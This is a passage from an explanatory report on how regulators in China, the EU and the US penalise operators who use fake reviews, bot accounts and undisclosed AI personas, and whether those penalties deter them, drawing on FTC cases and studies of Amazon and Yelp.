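Since September 1, 2025, China has required services that generate content with AI to add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible label too. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers about content that seems to be AI-generated, even if nobody has declared it. The rules also ban maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels.

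In Jen's case, the AI service, the marketing firm and the forum would therefore all have duties under China's rules, whereas the forum would have none under the disclosure laws in Europe and California. Chinese platforms must also verify their users' identities, which makes an operator easier to find but leaves people with much less anonymity.

However, the Chinese labels mostly concern content, not who is behind an account. A real customer must declare that a chatbot wrote her review, but a bot that reposts praise written by humans may have nothing to label.

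China's labelling rules contain no fines and refer officials to other laws. Much of the visible enforcement consists of campaigns. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a campaign whose targets included "water armies", or networks of paid commenters, that use AI to imitate real people and run accounts in bulk. It later said the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts. These totals do not show how many of the accounts were undisclosed agents, or whether any operator faced a penalty beyond losing an account.

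### The search for a first penalty

The closest American case is against TruHeight, the supplement company whose bot profiles allegedly posted software-generated comments. But the FTC relied on its rule about fake reviews and testimonials and on its general powers, not on a disclosure law. Labelling the software correctly would have made no difference if the company had still invented the customers.

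State attorneys general are also policing AI products through long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws instead of new AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

Character.AI offers chatbot characters, some of which present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A multi-state investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026). In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for users in any sale of the bankrupt company. Their announcement mentions no penalty. Character.AI's users chose to visit an AI chatbot service, so even a fine for its false therapists would not have penalised passing off an AI as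 an ordinary participant.

In 2023, police in China's Gansu province detained a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to write a false report of a fatal train crash, which appeared on more than 20 accounts. They suspected him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order offence, for spreading a false story rather than for passing off a program as a person.

There may be an earlier penalty that few people have heard of, since a small fine in one EU country or Chinese province could easily go unnoticed abroad. But authorities also have a reason to prefer other charges. An official can use the invoice to show that the marketing firm invented a customer, whereas punishing the firm for not disclosing that Jen was an AI generally requires proof that a program was writing her posts. Once the fake-customer case is ready, adding the disclosure charge means more work and, for a small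 firm in Europe, perhaps €30,000 more in fines.

The EU's disclosure duty had applied for only four months by early December 2026, less time than investigations usually take, so the lack of a fine there is not yet surprising. That explanation is weaker for California, which has had more than seven years to enforce its law.

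## Have the penalties deterred anyone?

No published study appears to show that a fine or settlement has reduced the number of fake participants in any market. There is better evidence that platforms can reduce what operators earn from a fake by deleting it quickly or warning the public. The lack of evidence for penalties doesn't prove that they can't work, because many imposed so far were too small to deter an operator who cared only about money.

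### When a penalty outweighs the gain

An operator that passes off AI agents as human participants weighs its gain from the deception against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter the operator.

Devumi's payment to New York could not have met this condition. The company, which sold followers, took in $15 million, and the $50,000 it paid New York was about 0.3% of that. Even if only 5% of the revenue, or $750,000, was profit, someone who knew in advance that New York would collect $50,000 would still have gone ahead. The payments to all three authorities totaled $350,000, less than half of that profit. The real profit was probably higher, since the FTC alleged that the business paid its owner alone $2.5 million.

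The Consumer Review Rule allows much larger penalties. The maximum was still $53,088 per violation in October 2026, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If a court counted every review as a violation and imposed the maximum for each, a business that posted 1,000 fake reviews would owe about $53 million. If the business expected to gain $1 million from the reviews, a chance of punishment of about 2% should deter it. If the court imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 19%. If it imposed a hundredth, the business would owe about $531,000 and still profit even if punishment were certain.

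The chance of a federal case is probably below 2%. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026), in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, count 4,963 businesses that the review site Yelp publicly accused of manipulating their reviews between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 450 a year. If these were the only offenders in the country and the FTC sued two of them every year, each would have about a 0.4% chance of being sued. The business with 1,000 fake reviews would then have an expected penalty of about $236,000, even at the maximum rate, and would go ahead. This estimate is rough. The risk could be higher because large schemes attract more attention and states can sue too, or lower because Yelp missed some offenders and is only one site.

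The result depends heavily on how much each fake review earns. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price. If Amazon takes 8% of each sale, the seller breaks even when the review brings in (1.175 − *m*) / (*m* − 0.08) extra sales, where *m* is the share of the price left after production costs. For a $25 product, that is 2.4 sales if it costs $15 to make and 8.1 if it costs $20. Fake reviews therefore pay best for products that are cheap to make relative to their price, which are often low-quality.

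He et al. left the risk of punishment out of this calculation, but it is easy to add. Suppose a fake review brings five extra sales of the product that costs $15 to make, so the seller gains about $21 after paying for the review. At the maximum penalty, a one-in-2,500 chance of being punished would cancel that gain, so even the 0.4% estimate should be more than enough to deter this seller.

A penalty would deter only a seller the FTC can reach. He et al. found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products in their sample, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. A seller in Shenzhen with no American assets may reasonably think it has almost no chance of having to pay.

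### What operators have paid

The table compares the main cases, with years measured from the start of the known conduct to the settlement, judgment or sentence. A dash means a gap in the record or, in the last column, no known separate penalty for an individual.

| Case | Revenue or gain | Ordered | Paid or due | Years | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Madison (2016) | $47 million US revenue in 2015 | $17.5 million | $1.66 million | At least 3 | — |
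| Devumi (2019) | $15 million revenue | $2.6 million | $350,000 | 4 | Owner banned from selling social media influence |
| Sunday Riley (2020) | — | Nothing | Nothing | 5 | Founder bound by the order |
| Three ticket brokers (2021) | $13.7 million revenue at one broker | $31 million | $3.7 million | About 4 | — |
| Six net neutrality lead generators (2021 and 2023) | Part of a $4.2 million campaign budget | $5 million | $5 million | 4 to 6 | — |
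| NGL (2024) | — | $5 million | $5 million | 2 | Founders barred from misrepresenting who sent messages |
| Charlie Javice, Frank (2025) | $175 million sale price | $310 million | — | 4 | 85 months in prison |
| TruHeight (2026) | — | $750,000 | $750,000 | — | Two principals share the payment |
| Elite Events (2026) | — | $10.7 million | $300,000 | — | Owners barred from buying tickets in other people's names |

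The $100 million SHEIN settlement is not in the table because the review allegations concerned suppressed criticism, not invented people.

Outsiders don't know how much profit most of these companies made, so it is hard to say which payments exceeded the gain. Ashley Madison's $1.66 million payment was clearly too small. The site earned more than $2.3 million from its $19 "Full Delete" service alone, according to CyberScoop's *Ashley Madison owners agree to pay $1.6M for lax cybersecurity*, and the complaint covered other deceptions too, including the fake women.

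Delay makes these penalties smaller still. If an operator can earn 10% a year on its money, a $1 million penalty that arrives after five years costs it about $620,000 in today's terms.

### Why the FTC suspends judgments

Ashley Madison, Devumi, the three ticket brokers and Elite Events all received suspended judgments, so they had to pay only about 3% to 13% of what the authorities had ordered.

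Edith Ramirez, who chaired the FTC in 2016, told sceptical reporters that the agency had suspended about 90% of the Ashley Madison penalty because the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt. She said the FTC wanted the operators to "feel the pain", but "we are not going to put somebody out of business". She called the payment far lower than the agency would have liked, and asked reporters to look at the rest of the order, which put the company under supervision for 20 years.

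An agency can have good practical reasons to accept less than the full judgment. It can't collect money that a company doesn't have, and if the company goes bankrupt, other creditors may get most of what is left. A settlement also spares the agency a long lawsuit that it could lose. The FTC based its decision on detailed financial records from the company, and the whole judgment becomes due if those records turn out to be false.

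Other operators can see the pattern. If an agency will take only what a defendant can afford, the most an operator can lose is roughly what it still owns when the agency catches it. An operator that spends its income as it arrives, or pays it out to relatives, has less to lose than one that saves. The suspended part of the judgment does little to change this, because a defendant owes it for lying about money, not for inventing more customers. A defendant who breaks the order faces separate penalties.

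Ramirez's reluctance to close a business also makes more sense for Ashley Madison, which had real members and could carry on without its fake ones, than for Devumi. Devumi had already shut, and it sold little except fakes, so it had no honest business to save.

### What the FTC lost in 2021

The Supreme Court's *AMG Capital* decision made it harder for the FTC to collect even what a company can afford to pay. The court reversed an order for a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Under Section 13(b), the FTC can still ask a court to stop a deceptive practice, but not to make the company give the money back.

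The FTC had brought dozens of cases a year under that provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The agency should still be able to win against a company that invented its own customers, but the remaining route is slower and requires it to pay for two cases and wait for both. A bill in the House of Representatives would have restored the old power for violations up to ten years old, but it did not become law. The ruling matters more for fake dating profiles than for fake reviews, which a formal rule now covers.

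But the FTC often recovered little even when it had the power to seek money. In 2011 it accepted $250,000 from Legacy Learning Systems, a seller of instructional DVDs, over reviews by paid promoters. *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2020) puts this at about 5% of the sales those promoters brought in. In 2020, five months before *AMG Capital*, the agency finalised a settlement with Sunday Riley over fake reviews that required no payment. The majority thought it had no sound basis for estimating what the company had earned from the reviews. Chopra dissented, arguing that courts let the FTC start from total sales and leave the company to prove which of them were honest. He added that if the full sum seemed excessive, the commissioners could have asked for a smaller one.

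The FTC also continued to obtain payments after 2021. The FTC (2022) announced that the clothing retailer Fashion Nova had agreed to pay $4.2 million over allegations that it hid reviews of less than four stars. *AMG Capital* therefore only partly explains why so many operators have paid so little.

Some lawyers think that a settlement without money can still deter. Megaris (2019) argues in *Customer Review Fraud Top of FTC's Priority List* that Chopra overstated his case. Sunday Riley had to keep detailed records of its advertising, under obligations that last until 2039, and would face heavy penalties if it broke the order. She writes that in her experience advising companies, this threat deters both the company under the order and others. She is well placed to know how her clients react, but a company that pays a lawyer to explain the FTC's rules is probably more cautious than one that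 tells its staff to hide their internet addresses.

### What happened when Amazon and Yelp acted

The most informative studies examine actions by platforms rather than courts. For the Amazon study, He and colleagues sent research assistants into the Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants found about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for five-star reviews, and the researchers then tracked each product's reviews and sales rank.

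Buying reviews raised ratings and sales, but only temporarily. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars before falling back within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for more than a month, but fell once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. One-star reviews then became more common, which suggests that many buyers felt cheated.

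Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews. The deletions seemed well targeted, but on average they came more than 100 days after the review appeared, and by then the seller had made the extra sales.

For a short period, however, Amazon deleted a large number of reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this did not get the usual boost in ratings, and He and colleagues used them as a comparison group to show that fake reviews increase sales. The same comparison shows that quick deletion removes the gain, but not whether the sellers then gave up or bought more reviews the following month.

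The Facebook groups seem to have recovered easily from enforcement, since new ones soon replaced those Facebook deleted. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 active groups with around 16,000 members each, though many people belonged to several. The market was therefore still busy after the FTC brought a case over paid Amazon reviews in February 2019 and announced the Sunday Riley settlement that October. Nobody had counted the groups before these cases, so the market could have been even busier then.

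Besides deleting reviews, Yelp can put a warning on a business's page for 90 days when it catches the business manipulating them. Watson and colleagues compared businesses that received warnings with about 150,000 others, using some 7.6 million reviews and adjusting for lasting differences between businesses. New reviews of the offenders became steadily more favourable for almost four years before the warning. The gap between their new ratings and those of the other businesses peaked at 0.32 stars about six months before the warning. When the warning appeared, the gap vanished and the number of reviews fell. Over the following three years, the difference in ratings was never statistically significant for the group as a whole.

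This is the strongest evidence that catching an operator can change what it does afterwards, but other explanations are possible. Yelp chose which businesses to warn, by criteria it doesn't publish, and it may have acted when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. It may also have filtered their later reviews more strictly. At the end of the three years, the ratings of the 3,214 businesses that Yelp warned about suspicious activity, as opposed to paying for reviews, were again about 0.1 stars above the expected level. That is roughly a third of their earlier peak, and might mean that some of the businesses had started again.

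The study also can't show whether the warnings deterred businesses that had not been caught. Yelp issued more warnings over time, which could mean more cheating or better detection.

### After a regulator punishes a competitor

To do much good, a penalty has to deter operators who haven't been caught. No study appears to have followed sellers or influencers after a regulator acted against one of their competitors, so the evidence comes from a few pairs of cases.

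NGL's settlement may have deterred its rival Sendit. Sendit allegedly carried on long after learning that it was under investigation itself, and stopped only in late 2024, a few months after NGL settled. It may instead have stopped because its lawyers lost patience.

The evidence from the ticket market is less encouraging. Two years after the judgments against the three brokers, Key Investment Group and REPS were each allegedly using many accounts to buy Taylor Swift and Beyoncé tickets. The FTC had brought no other BOTS Act case in the meantime, so brokers had little reason to expect one.

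The FTC accused Fashion Nova and SHEIN, two companies in the same industry, of suppressing bad reviews. Fashion Nova did this from as early as 2015 until November 2019, according to Ashfaq in *FTC Sends $2.4 million in Refunds to Consumers*, and its customers eventually received refunds averaging about $16. If SHEIN was still suppressing reviews after Fashion Nova settled in 2022, Fashion Nova's $4.2 million penalty evidently did not deter it, but the announcement of SHEIN's settlement doesn't make the dates clear. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that SHEIN did not admit liability and still disputes parts of the FTC's account.

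Devumi's closure did not end the trade in fake engagement either. Six years later, the NATO centre in Riga could still buy about 100,000 likes, views, comments and shares for €252.

### Other reasons why fakes increase or disappear

An operator can stop for reasons unrelated to a penalty. Ashley Madison's fake profiles ended in August 2014, before the hack and more than two years before the settlement. Fashion Nova's conduct also ended more than two years before it settled. The final payment can't have prompted either company to stop, though an investigation may have.

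Fear of a bad reputation is one possible reason. The FTC's majority suggested that publicity would hurt Sunday Riley even without a fine. Chopra replied that Sephora still sold the products and United Airlines still used the company as its skincare partner. The settlement didn't require the company to tell customers about the fake reviews, so many of them presumably never found out.

Customers do respond to a warning they see while they are choosing. Watson and colleagues showed 303 people a Yelp page for a café, with or without a warning that the café had offered to pay for reviews. The warning reduced their interest in the café from 4.84 to 4.26 on a seven-point scale, and only 65% of those who saw it read any reviews, compared with 78% of the others. *Red Flag! The Consequences of Alerting Consumer to Fake Reviews* suggests that shoppers who see such a warning over-correct for the fakes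 and judge the brand too harshly. That may be fair punishment if the business cheated, but not if a rival bought the fake reviews to get it into trouble.

Competition affects how much a business gains from cheating. *Fake It Till You Make It*, an earlier study of Yelp by Luca and Zervas, found that businesses are more likely to cheat when they have a weak reputation or many close rivals. It also found that Yelp filtered out about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. As an honest restaurant loses customers to a cheating neighbour, it has more reason to cheat too, whatever the penalty.

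Deterrence also depends on what faking costs, and AI has changed some of those costs more than others. On Amazon, the main expense is refunding the reviewer for the product, and only about 15% of the products in He's sample came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Using a language model to write the review doesn't make the product cheaper. But the marketing firm behind fellside_jen no longer has to pay somebody to chat about knees for months, so a penalty large enough to deter it in 2019 could be too small today. Even if the number of fakes has grown since the first cases, the penalties may have had some effect, because there might have been more fakes without them.

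### The operators missing from the table

The known cases are a poor sample of operators because most came to light through bad luck or carelessness. Hackers exposed Ashley Madison, and Chopra says whistleblowers exposed Sunday Riley, whose founder had put her instructions in an email. More careful operators don't appear in the table, so the typical operator is probably less likely to be punished than the cases suggest, and any punishment probably takes longer to arrive.

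The table also leaves out anyone who read about Devumi and decided not to start a similar business. Deterrence worked on these people, but no court has a record of them, so even a long list of cases can't show how well penalties work.

AI agents will probably make the sample more biased, because an operator with hardly any staff has fewer insiders who might expose it.

Researchers could avoid this problem by sampling the market instead of court records. They could visit the same kinds of recruitment groups before and after a law changes, and compare sellers the law can reach with sellers it can't. The Consumer Review Rule would have suited such a study well, because it took effect on a known date and a seller in Ohio has much more to fear from it than one in Shenzhen. No one appears to have published such a study of the Rule, or of newer British or EU penalties.

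### Likelier or larger penalties?

Some penalties need to be larger. A penalty smaller than the gain, like Devumi's, can't deter someone who cares only about money, even if every offender is caught.

Above that level, the simple model predicts that doubling the chance of being caught deters as much as doubling the penalty. The record suggests that doubling the chance works better, mainly because so many defendants can't pay. Elite Events' owners owe $300,000 of a $10.7 million penalty. If the penalty had been $21 million, they would presumably still owe $300,000, so the larger penalty would do no more to deter a competitor from copying them. A higher chance of being caught would deter that competitor more, even if the sum stayed the same.

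The studies of platforms support the same conclusion, though less directly. Quick deletion on Amazon removed the gain, and Yelp's warnings were followed by years of normal ratings, without anyone paying a fine. No comparable study shows that a larger fine changed what operators did.

Making penalties more likely does harm if authorities do it by relying on weak evidence. If a detector wrongly flags many real people, more enforcement would punish more of them. Very large penalties make each mistake worse, and may push an innocent company to settle because it can't risk losing.

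Penalties that don't depend on the operator's ability to pay avoid part of this trade-off. Prison, as in Javice's case, is one such penalty, but it requires strong proof. A personal ban, like the one on Devumi's owner, is easier to obtain.

Courts can also stop an operator before the case ends, a power that *AMG Capital* left intact. Newsroom America reports that in October 2026 a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation and its chief executive, whom the FTC accuses of using deceptive reviews and false promises to sell help to victims of sexual blackmail. Such an order doesn't bring refunds by itself, but it stops the income within months. Most of the operators in the table had years to collect theirs.
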